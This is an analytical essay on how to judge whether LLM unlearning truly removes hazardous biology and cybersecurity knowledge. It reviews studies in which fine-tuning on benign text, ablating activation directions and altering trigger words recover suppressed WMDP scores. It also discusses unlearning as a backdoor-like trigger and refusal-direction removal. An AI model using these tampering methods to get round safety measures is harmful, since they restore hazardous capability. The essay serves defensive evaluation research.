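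Text may also teach the model more. Qian and colleagues split MMLU at random by question, whereas Deeb and Roger kept whole categories apart. A passage written for one chemistry question could therefore help with another chemistry question in the test. This might explain why the 13-point gap on MMLU is so much larger than the others. Training a model that never learned the facts on the same text would show how much of the gap comes from what the text teaches.

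*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* includes a related comparison. Feng and colleagues took the NPO model, which had unlearned from questions, and the RMU model, which had unlearned from articles, and fine-tuned each on questions and, separately, on articles. Relearning tended to need fewer samples when the attack data had the same format as the unlearning data.

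The RMU result fits what Qian and colleagues found, and it is striking because articles worked better even though the test consisted of questions. The NPO result is harder to interpret because questions matched the format of both the model's unlearning data and the test. The NPO model may have recovered faster because the questions trained it in the test's format. A third model, unlearned with NPO from articles, would help to separate the two explanations.

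Deeb and Roger also varied the format of the unlearning data. GradDiff did best when unlearning, attack and test all used multiple-choice questions and the unlearning loss counted only the answer. RMU did better when the unlearning text was only related to the tested facts. So a method's apparent robustness depends partly on how similar the unlearning, attack and test data are, and an attacker can choose a format the developer didn't plan for. Testers should run both attacks and report the higher score.

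### How much of the test the attack data contain

Testing a model on held-out facts rules out that fine-tuning taught it the answers only if the fine-tuning data doesn't contain those facts. A tester can check questions for overlap, as Deeb and Roger did, but checking the long articles in WMDP's forget sets is harder. In *SHRED*, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many of the benchmark's answers those articles contain.

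They searched the articles for every word of at least seven characters in each correct answer, excluding common function words. At least one such word appeared in the forget set for 92.9% of the biology answers and 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers.

An article can share a word with a question without containing the fact it tests, though. Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and found only one in which the article would have helped with the question. In another, the word "special" in the answer had matched "specially" in an article on an unrelated topic. They estimate that the articles cover 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions, but a fifth of the 46.1% match rate is about 9%. Five examples are also too few to support a precise figure, because one in five is compatible with a true share of helpful matches from under 1% to about 70%.

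They also call 46.1% an upper bound, which isn't quite right. The search would have missed the answer "1889" in an article about the Eiffel Tower because the answer has only four characters.

Hu and colleagues didn't examine the biology matches in the same way. Many of those are probably accidental too, but question writers worked from papers in the biology forget set, so real overlap is much more likely there. When an attack trains on a large share of the forget set, a gain in the cybersecurity score is therefore harder to attribute to facts learned from that training than an equal gain in biology.

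SHRED, the unlearning method that Hu and colleagues propose, lowers the probability of the most informative words in the forget set, but it lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Cyber score by only about 3 to 5 points. They attribute the small drop to the mismatch between the articles and the questions, and think that RMU achieves larger drops because it disrupts the whole subject, including facts that the articles never mention. If they are right, a low cybersecurity score after RMU is weak evidence that RMU removed any particular fact.

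The relearning experiment by Hu and colleagues shows a simple way to measure leakage directly. It uses TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, and gives the models no answer options. They fine-tuned several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 questions in the forget set and recorded the average probability each model gave to the right answers. They did the same with a model that had never trained on the forget set.

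| Model | Rise in the average probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.05 |
| SHRED | 0.15 |
| NPO | 0.47 |
| RMU | 0.67 |

The 0.05 is the gain from training on the 40 questions when a model has nothing to recover. If the average covers all 400 questions, a rise of 0.5 on the 40 training questions alone would produce that gain, so even it may not be leakage. Subtracting the 0.05 leaves 0.42 for NPO and 0.62 for RMU, so both models had kept a good deal of knowledge about the invented authors.

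This rise isn't directly comparable with Phi-1.5's gain on the multiple-choice version of TOFU, because the two experiments used different amounts of training and different measures of success. Still, a test without options has no cues for a model to learn, which may be part of why the ignorant model in Hu and colleagues' experiment improved so little.

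## Fine-tune on text that contains no multiple-choice questions

A tester can also fine-tune on text that contains no questions. For example, if an unlearned model gets the Eiffel Tower question wrong, the tester could fine-tune it on a few gardening articles that don't mention the tower or include any multiple-choice questions. If the model then picks 1889, it can't have learned the date or the answer format from those articles.

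For hazardous knowledge, the equivalent is benign text, which has no hazardous content and no multiple-choice questions. Because it has no answer options, the model can't learn directly from it to pick the longest one. Some caution is still needed, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* often scored higher after training on biology papers full of errors.

If fine-tuning on benign text raises the score, the main remaining explanation is repair. Unlearning can damage a model so badly that it writes gibberish about the forgotten subject, and training on ordinary prose might undo some of that damage. But repair, like relearning the answer format, only lets a model use knowledge it already has.

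Repair can also restore the model's ability to guess answers it doesn't know. The original model earned some of its points by ruling out implausible options or following cues, and the damage may have stopped it from doing that. Such points matter on WMDP-Bio, where even the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* scored 41.2% on the full test. In a model of similar strength, a rise from 25% to 40% after fine-tuning on benign text might involve no hazardous knowledge, but a rise to 60% almost certainly would.

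### Ten papers on ordinary biology

Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on samples from the forget set, from a retain set of papers on non-hazardous biology, and from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They used between 5 and 1,000 samples each time. Ten retain-set samples recovered most of the lost accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell by less than 2 points. With 1,000, all three models recovered fully.

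Only the RMU results come from fine-tuning on text without questions. For the other two models, Łucki and colleagues turned even the Wikipedia articles into multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Form of the fine-tuning data | Before | After 5 forget-set samples | After 10 retain-set samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Article text | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | Multiple-choice questions | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
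| DPO | Multiple-choice questions | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning on ten papers from the retain set raised the RMU model's score by 31.7 points, or about 404 more correct answers. Training cut each paper off at 1,024 tokens, so together they came to at most about 10,000. The model can't have learned the answers to 400 questions on hazardous biology from them, especially as the retain set leaves hazardous biology out. The papers also raised the score nearly as much as the five hazardous abstracts did, so the hazardous content of those abstracts probably contributed little.

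Each article appeared as a reply to a request for a research article, and the reply began with "Of course". Fine-tuning therefore also trained the RMU model on complying with requests and writing fluent answers. This matters less for RMU than for a model that refuses, and letter scoring doesn't require a fluent answer.

The NPO and DPO results belong with the attacks that use multiple-choice questions on a neighbouring subject, but relearning the format is a poor explanation for them. During unlearning, both models had trained on ordinary biology questions so that they would keep answering them, and the ten samples came from the same collection. Before the attack, they still scored 52.1% and 49.7% on MMLU, compared with 58.1% for the original model, so they could still use answer letters well on most subjects.

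WikiText should be the cleanest of the three sources for RMU, since most Wikipedia articles have nothing to do with biology. Łucki and colleagues plot the WikiText results as curves but give no values. They support their claim that unrelated information reverses unlearning with figures from the retain set. "Unrelated" is a little strong for that set, because it contains ordinary biology papers that share much of their vocabulary with the unlearned subject.

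### A model trained only to refuse

The DPO model is a good test of whether a score rises because the model stops refusing. Letter scoring ignores refusals, so a model that had only learned to begin with a refusal should keep its original score of 64.4%, but the DPO model scored 27.9%.

The reason is in the training data, where the reply that the model learned to avoid for each hazardous question was the correct letter followed by the correct answer. DPO could therefore lower the probability of the correct letter as well as raise the probability of a refusal.

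In the Eiffel Tower example, the logits for A, B, C and D are 0, 0, 2 and 0. If the model learns to subtract 2 from its highest logit, all four become equal and its answer is a random guess, even though it still encodes the date. If it learns to subtract 3, it will avoid C altogether and score below chance on the questions it would otherwise answer best.

Tests that don't change the weights suggest that something like this happened. Łucki and colleagues found that early versions of the DPO model depended heavily on the chat template, the markers that present a prompt as a message in a conversation. One version, trained without the template, scored 45.9% without it and 61.7% with it, close to the original model's 63.5% with the template. Another version, trained only with the template, scored 28.7% with it and 46.8% without it. Adding or removing a few markers can't supply biology knowledge,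 so the model must already have had it. The final DPO model was trained on a mixture of both kinds of prompt, which closed the gap between scores with and without the template.

The final model also seems to work out many answers before suppressing them. Łucki and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next token. Reading the four letters off the best layer gave 48.2% for DPO, 38.6% for NPO and 31.8% for RMU. (Their discussion gives 56% for DPO, so the exact figure is uncertain, but both are far above 27.9%.)

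Refusal training caused the low score, though not only by making the model refuse. The ten practice questions that raised the score to 57.0% probably stopped the model from avoiding answer letters it already had reason to choose. Most of the extra points still came from knowledge, so dismissing the gain as "the model just stopped refusing" would lead to the wrong conclusion about whether the knowledge was there.

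This also makes the DPO model a useful positive control, because nobody expects refusal training to remove knowledge. A model that had lost the knowledge should recover far less than the DPO model under the same attack. NPO's gain was only about 6 points smaller than DPO's, and RMU's was larger, even though the RMU model had no practice questions. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deeper unlearning in NPO, since it held up better than the other two across their attacks. But it lost more general ability than RMU.

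The missing run is to fine-tune the DPO model on article text. It would show whether the model's multiple-choice score recovers only after training on letter answers, or whether training on any ordinary writing is enough.

### Scores that recover while the writing stays broken

If benign text raises the score by repairing a model's output, the model's writing should improve along with its score. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* includes an experiment on RMU in which this didn't happen.

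The researchers had GPT-4 write several paragraphs of general background on the terms in 15 WMDP questions, then remove anything that answered the questions. They fine-tuned an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on this text. Then they tested the model on multiple-choice questions and, separately, on questions without options. GPT-4 scored the written answers from 1 to 10.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Multiple-choice accuracy | Score for written answers |
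|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.8% | 5.9 |
| After RMU | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| After RMU and fine-tuning | 48.1% | 2.2 |
| After RMU, with the altered layer reset before fine-tuning | 40.3% | 4.8 |

Fine-tuning recovered 83% of the lost multiple-choice accuracy but only 9% of the lost score for written answers. Most written answers still repeated a single token over and over, so a recovered ability to write about the subject can't explain the higher accuracy.

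The last row shows the reverse. The researchers zeroed the weights of the layer that RMU had altered, then fine-tuned the model. Its writing improved greatly, but its multiple-choice accuracy ended up about 8 points lower than with fine-tuning alone. An attacker would probably prefer this model, even though a tester who looked only at multiple-choice accuracy would call it safer than the model that was only fine-tuned.

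For other unlearning methods, the written answers recovered. Gradient ascent lowered the score to 1.7, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.2. NPO lowered it to 1.0, and fine-tuning raised it to 5.1. No answer letters or options were involved, so the answer format can't explain these gains. But repaired fluency could explain part of them, because the judge also rewards relevance, and fluent but wrong answers look more relevant than gibberish. RMU is more informative because its accuracy rose without a recovery in fluency.

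### How closely the text must relate to the subject

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* also compares different kinds of text on a model unlearned with gradient ascent:

| Fine-tuning text | Multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP |
|---|---|
| None | 24.7% |
| Gibberish | 25.1% |
| Relevant general knowledge in German | 43.8% |
| Relevant general knowledge in English | 47.8% |

Training on gibberish had almost no effect on the score, so changing the weights a little isn't enough to bring it back. Training on the German text produced about four-fifths of the gain from the English text. The German text gave the model no practice in reading or writing English or in answering English multiple-choice questions, so the gain must have come mainly from the text's subject matter.

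The two remaining explanations are that the subject matter brought suppressed knowledge back, or that the text taught the model something that helped it answer the questions. GPT-4 wrote the text around terms from WMDP questions, and the filter could have missed some answers. Background knowledge in the text can also help a model rule out wrong options, even if the text doesn't include the right one.

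One can check this by taking a model that never had the knowledge and fine-tuning it on the same text. The researchers did this with invented authors. They trained Phi-1.5, which had no knowledge of the authors, on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each, then asked it for other titles. It never named one. A model that had learned the authors and then unlearned them succeeded up to 40% of the time, though this fell to 20% with more training. The researchers ran similar checks for lists of names and for Harry Potter, but not for WMDP. No existing model lacks knowledge of biology the way Phi-1.5 lacked knowledge of the invented authors, but the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* would now be a reasonable substitute.

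Gibberish is also an extreme comparison, because fine-tuning on it can't repair a model's writing and might make it worse. Fine-tuning on fluent text about an unrelated subject, such as Wikipedia articles on sport, would separate the effect of training on ordinary language from the effect of the subject.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, offer a theory that would explain why the subject of the fine-tuning text matters. They compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. During unlearning, the model learns to associate words from the forget set with disrupted activations. Afterwards, even one of those words in an otherwise harmless question can make it misbehave. On this view, unlearning hides knowledge behind the trigger words instead of erasing it.

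Łucki and colleagues describe RMU in much the same way. Once the model detects a hazardous concept, its activations stay distorted for the rest of the prompt. When they inserted stray characters into the words that trigger this distortion, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same altered questions. They hadn't changed its weights, so it must still have had most of the knowledge the original model used.

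If the trigger theory is right, ordinary biology papers should make especially good attack data. They contain many of the trigger words in normal sentences, and the model has to stop reacting to those words to predict the sentences well. Football articles contain few of the words, so training on them should do little to change the reaction. A model's score could therefore recover after fine-tuning on cell biology and stay near chance after fine-tuning on football, with the same knowledge in its weights both times.

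Dang and colleagues derive part of their theory by assuming that the disturbance is small and random, which is hard to reconcile with RMU's very large fixed vector. The theory is better treated as a plausible account of why related text works than as proof that the knowledge survives. They also cite Doshi and Stickland, and Łucki and colleagues, for evidence that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can bring back unlearned knowledge. Tasks differ somewhat from benign text, though, because a task that consists of questions and answers may also get a model to start answering again.

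### Wikipedia and biology papers against eight methods

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison of this kind in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including RMU, GradDiff and TAR, and saved eight versions of the model for each method. Adding one more published TAR model gave them 65 unlearned models to attack.

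None of the nine fine-tuning attacks used multiple-choice questions. Four used papers from the biology forget set, four used ordinary biology papers from the retain set, and one used WikiText. A single training step on 64 papers from the retain set raised WMDP-Bio accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

A gain of 25 points is about 318 more correct answers. The model was trained for a single pass on 64 samples of at most 512 tokens each, or fewer than 33,000 tokens in total. That is very little text from which to learn hundreds of facts, and none of it gave the model practice with answer letters. For those six methods, unlearning must have left a good deal of usable knowledge or ability in place. This is much better evidence than the RMU result alone, because it covers methods that work in quite different ways.

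Che and colleagues grouped their attacks by which models they succeeded against. Fine-tuning on WikiText fell into the same group as pruning, which deletes a model's least important weights, and prompt attacks that don't use the model's gradients. The attacks with biology text formed a separate group. This grouping doesn't measure how many points the models gained, but it fits the idea that text on the forgotten subject acts on the suppression more directly than WikiText does.

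WikiText is also likely to make a weaker attack because Che and colleagues had used it as the retain set during unlearning. Every method had already trained the model to keep handling Wikipedia articles normally, so further training on them would have had little to correct. The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B has the same problem, since its developers also used WikiText. For a fair attack with unrelated text, a tester should choose a source that wasn't used in unlearning.

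The amount of training also differs between the two studies. Che and colleagues say that all their fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, but their list of settings gives 50 steps on 400 samples for WikiText. Łucki and colleagues' setup would take 1,500 steps on 500 samples, at a learning rate four times as high. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because the two groups scaled their updates differently and each step in the shorter run used eight samples instead of one. Even if fine-tuning on WikiText recovered little in the shorter run, it could recover much more in the longer one.

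However, ten samples in the longer setup amount to only 30 steps, and that was enough for RMU to reach 61.6% with biology papers. So the number of steps can't fully explain the difference. To find out how much the subject matters, a tester would have to train the same unlearned model on WikiText and on biology papers with all else equal, then repeat both runs with more steps. If the two scores converge in the longer runs, the subject mainly affected how fast the score rose.

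A large gain from fine-tuning on WikiText would be very strong evidence of suppressed knowledge, because the text has so little to do with the test. A small gain would be much weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, since the training may have been too short or the text may not have affected whatever was suppressing the knowledge.

Even developers who never release their weights can use the WikiText attack to estimate how vulnerable a model is to prompt attacks, which anyone with access to a chatbot can attempt. In the study by Che and colleagues, the WikiText attack's success against a model correlated with the success of prompt attacks, including a private one from the UK AI Security Institute. A short fine-tuning run also takes far less work than designing good prompt attacks.

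### Defences that claim to resist unrelated text

Of the eight methods, only TAR resisted most of the fine-tuning. Just one of the nine attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. But the TAR model was badly damaged. It scored 1.2 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model. Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for this reason.

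TAR may do more than damage the model generally. GradDiff left a model that wrote just as badly, but that model reached 67% on WMDP-Bio under the strongest attack. This casts some doubt on the explanation that the TAR model was simply too broken for a short attack to repair. We can't tell from these attacks whether TAR removes knowledge or only slows down retraining.

Tian and Zhou propose a newer defence, ALMPU, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* (AAAI 2026), and say that it resists fine-tuning on small amounts of unrelated data. ALMPU first finds the attention heads (the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another) that respond most to hazardous text. It then alternates between applying the RMU loss to the model's weights and, with the weights fixed, looking for small changes to the selected heads that restore the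 original model's output on hazardous text.

The aim is for unlearning to hold even when something disturbs the model, as a fine-tuning attack would. But in Tian and Zhou's description, the step that updates the weights doesn't use the disturbances found in the other step, so it is unclear how the weights would learn to withstand them.

The experiment doesn't match the claim either. Tian and Zhou say they fine-tuned each model on examples from the forget set, which is about as far from unrelated data as possible. They report that ALMPU did better than the other methods under this attack. A defence that withstands fine-tuning on hazardous text may well withstand fine-tuning on Wikipedia too, but someone would need to test that.

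Their attack also looks weak. After fine-tuning on ten forget-set samples, their RMU model reached 48.4% accuracy and their DPO model 54.5%, where guessing would give about 25%. (They report 100% minus accuracy, so these scores appear as 51.6% and 45.5%.) Łucki and colleagues, also starting from Zephyr-7B, used only five forget-set samples and raised DPO to 57.3% and RMU to 62.4%, which is 14 points higher for RMU. The two groups may have used different RMU models or prompts, but an attack that recovers so much less from a method known to be fragile could also miss knowledge in a new one.

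Testers can use the same comparison to check any new defence. Before crediting the defence for a low score after fine-tuning on benign text, they should run the identical attack on the published RMU model. If ten ordinary biology papers don't raise that model's score to around 60%, the attack needs more work. Testers should then attack the new defence with both biology papers and unrelated articles, at several learning rates. They should use far more than the 50 samples at which Tian and Zhou's comparison stops, since Łucki and colleagues needed up to 1,000 to recover all three of their models fully.

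## Estimate how much of the gain is knowledge, method by method

Once the control runs have finished, a tester can estimate how much of a gain depends on knowledge. The arithmetic takes only a few lines, but keeping track of its assumptions is harder, as is deciding what to do when a study has left out a control.

### The calculation

Start by correcting for guessing. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, then:

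*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

A score of 62% then corresponds to knowledge of about 49% of the answers, and a score of 26% corresponds to about 1%.

Next, subtract what the same fine-tuning does for an ignorant model, and compare the remainder with what there was to recover:

share of the loss recovered = (unlearned model's gain − ignorant model's gain) / (original model's score after the attack − unlearned model's score before it − ignorant model's gain)

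In the earlier example, the unlearned model went from 26% to 62% and the ignorant model from 25% to 35%. If the original model scores 66% after the same attack, the share is (36 − 10) / (66 − 26 − 10), or 87%. Correcting for guessing first wouldn't change this figure, because it divides the numerator and denominator by the same 0.75. The correction does matter when estimating how much the model knows, because the 26 points left after the subtraction correspond to about 35% of the questions.

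The weakest part of the calculation is the formula's assumption that format and knowledge effects are additive, meaning that the attack adds the same number of points for format and cues regardless of a model's knowledge. A cue earns points only on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose learning to choose the longest option raises the score of a model with no relevant knowledge from 25% to 42%. A model that can answer 60% of the questions from knowledge can use the cue only on the other 40%, so it gains about 7 points. Subtracting 17 would remove about 10 points that came from knowledge.

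The subtraction removes too little of the gain that comes from relearning the answer format. In the earlier example, losing a strong preference for A did not raise the ignorant model's score, but it added 45 points for a model that knew 60% of the facts. Subtracting the ignorant model's gain leaves all 45 points counted as knowledge. That is correct for testing whether the facts were in the weights, but not for testing whether the attack revived them. Only the format controls, such as text scoring, can help with the second test.

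The safer comparison described earlier, between scores after the attack, avoids the problem with cues:

share of the original's knowledge available = (unlearned − ignorant) / (original − ignorant)

In the example, this is (62 − 35) / (66 − 35), again 87%. This formula still assumes that the ignorant model is about as good as the others at using cues and at guessing from general knowledge. Both formulas also assume that the unlearned model learned no more from the attack data than the ignorant one did.

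The tester should also measure MMLU accuracy before and after the attack, since MMLU tests general subjects in the same A-to-D answer format. If it rises along with the hazard score, the attack has probably repaired a general ability.

Finally, each score has a sampling error. For accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On the 1,273 questions of WMDP-Bio, a score of 50% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, and the difference between two such scores has a margin of about 4.

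### Six unlearned models after training on maths

The LessWrong post about the NPO model that scored well but wrote incoherently also includes a fine-tuning experiment well suited to trying out the calculation. The post's author fine-tuned each of six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. GSM8K contains no hazardous biology, and its answers are numbers, not letters. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio.

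Two of the methods are new here. IDK-AP trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. ILU is added to other methods and is meant to stop later fine-tuning from undoing the unlearning.

| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio, before and after | MMLU, before and after | Share of the WMDP-Bio loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1%, then 69.5% | 62.5%, then 59.2% | 92% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0%, then 57.8% | 65.3%, then 59.4% | 61% |
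| GradDiff | 26.4%, then 54.1% | 24.9%, then 54.7% | 59% |
| NPO | 26.8%, then 49.3% | 54.6%, then 52.8% | 48% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2%, then 44.3% | 54.7%, then 57.1% | 37% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2%, then 40.4% | 47.3%, then 41.1% | 14% |

All six scores rose. The post's text counts only five, apparently because it sets GradDiff aside as confounded.

The last column divides each gain by the distance between the unlearned model's starting score and 73.2%. It leaves out two of the corrections because nobody gave the maths training to a model that lacked the knowledge, and the post doesn't list the original model's score after the same training. The author says the experiment included matched fine-tuning of the original, so that score may be in the linked code repository, which is worth checking before citing these figures.

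The missing score probably wouldn't change the RMU estimate much. Maths training lowered the RMU model's MMLU score by 3.3 points. If it lowered the original model's WMDP-Bio score by about as much, to 70%, the RMU model would have recovered 99% of its loss instead of 92%. Sampling error alone gives the 92% a range of roughly 84% to 99%.

The lack of an ignorant model matters more. *Deep Ignorance* reports that its filtered model scored 41.2% on the full WMDP-Bio and that always choosing the longest option scores 46%. The next table uses the formula for scores after the attack, with each of these figures in place of the ignorant model's score and 73.2% as the original model's score.

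| Unlearning method | Ignorant model at 25% | Ignorant model at 41.2% | Ignorant model at 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| ILU-RMU | 68% | 52% | 43% |
| GradDiff | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| NPO | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| NPO-ILU | 40% | 10% | None |
| IDK-AP | 32% | None | None |

These figures estimate how much of the original model's knowledge each model could use after the maths training. For RMU, the estimate hardly depends on the floor, the score a model would get without that knowledge. The floor would have to be about 66% for the estimate to fall to half, and even Llama 3.3 70B got only 54.7% from the answer options alone. For NPO, the choice of floor moves the estimate from half to an eighth, so we can tell little about how much of the 22.5-point gain is knowledge until someone measures the floor. The true floor could also be higher than 46%, because Llama-3-8B is stronger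 than the filtered models and may infer more from general biology.

### What an intact MMLU score rules out

Before the maths training, the RMU model scored 62.5% on MMLU, close to the 64% that Che and colleagues measured for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it could evidently still choose among four options and answer with a letter. The maths training then lowered MMLU slightly while it raised WMDP-Bio by 41.4 points, or 527 more correct answers. If RMU had damaged the model's use of the answer format in general and the maths training had repaired it, the MMLU score would also have fallen and then recovered.

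The model could still have lost the ability to follow the answer format on hazardous biology alone. According to *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, RMU disrupts the activations only when the context looks hazardous. MMLU questions rarely trigger this disruption, so a good MMLU score can't show whether the model can still answer with a letter when it occurs. The RMU version of Zephyr-7B is consistent with this, since it often failed to give a valid letter on WMDP-Bio but rarely on general questions.

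A tester could check for this by asking questions that contain the trigger vocabulary and also supply the answer. For example, the prompt could state that a virology journal published its first issue in 1955, then ask for the year and offer four years to choose from. A model that gets this wrong but does well on the same question about a gardening journal has lost the answer format, or the ability to read at all, on that topic. The post's author didn't run this kind of check.

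For RMU, though, the conclusion about knowledge doesn't depend on the result. Even if maths training restored only the ability to pick a letter for biology questions, the model still needed knowledge to pick the right one, and it scored 69.5%. The weights must have held most of that knowledge all along. This agrees with what Łucki and colleagues found with ten biology papers, and maths problems are much further from the subject. The score also counts against the trigger theory's prediction that text without trigger words should do little to an RMU model.

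### The other five models

The GradDiff model started at chance on both tests, and the maths training raised both scores by nearly 30 points, which looks like general repair. The author therefore treats the model as confounded, which is right when asking how GradDiff had suppressed the score. But repair can't supply biology that the model doesn't have, and the 54.1% it reached is above every floor in the table.

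If we take the original model's MMLU score as 64%, the repaired GradDiff model had about 76% of the original's above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 60% on WMDP-Bio. The larger deficit on WMDP-Bio might reflect knowledge that GradDiff removed, or suppression that maths training didn't undo. For RMU, the corresponding figures are 88% and 92%, so no deficit specific to hazardous biology remained.

IDK-AP gained only 5.2 points, or 66 more correct answers. Treating the two scores as independent gives a margin of error of 3.8 points either way, so the gain is probably real. A tester with the individual answers could calculate a narrower margin. For example, if 133 answers changed from wrong to right and 67 from right to wrong, the standard error would be about √(133 + 67) / 1,273, or 1.1 points, and the margin would be 2.2 points.

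IDK-AP had already lost a lot of accuracy on MMLU, and the maths training lowered it further, to 41.1%. A model with such low general accuracy would do badly on biology even if unlearning had not affected its biology knowledge, so the small gain isn't evidence that the knowledge was removed. By the same comparison as before, the model had 41% of the original's above-chance accuracy on MMLU and 32% on WMDP-Bio, a small difference.

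NPO-ILU's score rose 17.1 points to 44.3%, or 218 more correct answers. The post calls this increase slight and dismisses it as a change in which letter ranks highest, because the model writes incoherent text. But 218 is far too many for letters changing at random, so the changes must have followed either knowledge or cues. At a score of 44.3%, cues could explain the whole increase.

ILU-RMU recovered much less than RMU, but ILU may not be the reason. The RMU model came from the company Scale AI and the other five from a research group called OPTML, so the two models may also differ in other ways. Even if ILU did help, it may only have made the knowledge harder to recover by fine-tuning, without removing it.

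### Directions, refusals and reasons

The author also attacked the models without training them. For each model, the author averaged the difference between its activations and the original model's on forget-set prompts, then removed that direction. The best results were 53.9% for RMU, 57.9% for ILU-RMU, 56.4% for NPO and 42.1% for IDK-AP. Removing random directions had no significant effect, and MMLU stayed flat. GradDiff and NPO-ILU showed no confirmed recovery.

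NPO's 49.3% after maths training might have come from cues, but its 56.4% after the stronger attack corresponds to about 38% of the original model's knowledge, even with the floor at 46%. The author tried 16 settings for NPO and reported the best result, which could have added 2 or 3 points by luck. The two attacks gave estimates that differ by a factor of three, so a tester should use the stronger attack and treat the result as a minimum estimate.

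In another test, the author found and removed a direction that controlled refusals in the ILU-RMU model. The refusal rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%, but WMDP-Bio accuracy didn't recover, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. So whatever kept this model from answering biology questions was separate from its ordinary refusals. This is less surprising given that letter scoring mostly ignores refusals.

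The test didn't work on the other five models. Removing the direction only partly reduced refusals in the RMU model. IDK-AP had few refusals to remove, since it already complied with most of the harmful requests, while the original model refused 98% of them. GradDiff and the two NPO models were too damaged for their results to be meaningful.

The author then read what two of the models wrote on questions they began to answer correctly after the removal of a forget-set direction, not after the maths training. For comparison, the author also read answers that were correct both before and after the removal.

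| Model and answers | Reasoning supports the answer | Text doesn't support the answer | Text contradicts the answer or makes no sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, newly correct | 40% | 23% | 37% |
| RMU, correct throughout | 63% | 0% | 37% |
| ILU-RMU, newly correct | 47% | 10% | 43% |
| ILU-RMU, correct throughout | 60% | 10% | 30% |

The post is right that benchmark accuracy overstates recovery, but 40% isn't the share of the gain that came from knowledge. A model that scores 53.9% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest gets about 29% of its correct answers by luck, so even a completely successful attack would leave many correct answers without good reasons. The contradictions were also about as common among answers that had been correct throughout as among recovered ones, while the original model contradicted itself only about 7% of the time. Much of the bad reasoning therefore comes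 from lasting damage to the models' writing.

The samples were also small. Every percentage in the table is consistent with a sample of 30 answers, and at that size 40% would have a margin of error of about 18 points either way. An even smaller check after the maths training found a similar pattern, but the author knew which answers came from which condition.

All of these results come from one person's short course project, which was not peer reviewed. The RMU gain is large enough that this hardly matters, but the finer comparisons between methods need repeating before anyone relies on them.

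### When a broken model looks robust

A low score after an attack can mean that the model has lost the knowledge or that it can no longer answer questions. Che and colleagues report the figures needed to check for the second possibility. For each method, the table shows the version with the best trade-off between unlearning and general ability. The strongest attack is whichever change to the weights or activations raised the WMDP-Bio score most. MT-Bench scores here run from 0 to 1. The last column is calculated from the original model's WMDP-Bio score of 71% under attack.

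| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after the strongest attack | MMLU | MT-Bench | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 71% | 64% | 0.78 | – |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 59% | 0.76 | 100% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 67% | 52% | 0.13 | 91% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 61% | 0.76 | 89% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 65% | 59% | 0.71 | 86% |
| PB&J | 31% | 64% | 63% | 0.78 | 83% |
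| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 64% | 60% | 0.71 | 82% |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 59% | 0.68 | 69% |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 54% | 0.12 | 19% |

TAR is clearly the most robust method by WMDP-Bio alone, but its MT-Bench score is so low that an attacker would have little use for the model. A good robustness score doesn't show that a defense is useful if the developer could have got the same score by ruining the model.

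Che and colleagues guard against this with an unlearning score. They subtract the fall in general ability from the fall in WMDP-Bio accuracy, then divide by how far the original model's WMDP-Bio accuracy was above chance. General ability is a weighted average of MT-Bench (half), MMLU (a quarter) and a set of exam questions called AGIEval (a quarter). TAR lowered WMDP-Bio accuracy by 0.42 and general ability by 0.38, so its score is 0.04 / 0.45, or 0.09. Representation rerouting, which redirects activations on hazardous topics, scored 0.96. However, the score is based on the model before the attack, so it doesn't measure how well the unlearning lasts.

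The earlier comparison with GradDiff showed that broken writing doesn't fully explain TAR's low score. TAR also got 54% on MMLU, so it could still choose answer letters on general subjects. The table has no MMLU scores from after the attacks, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning repaired the TAR model or damaged it further.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced TAR, claims that the method improves resistance to tampering "while preserving benign capabilities". That claim is generous, because according to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the TAR paper reports that MMLU accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of 30% of the model's lead over guessing.

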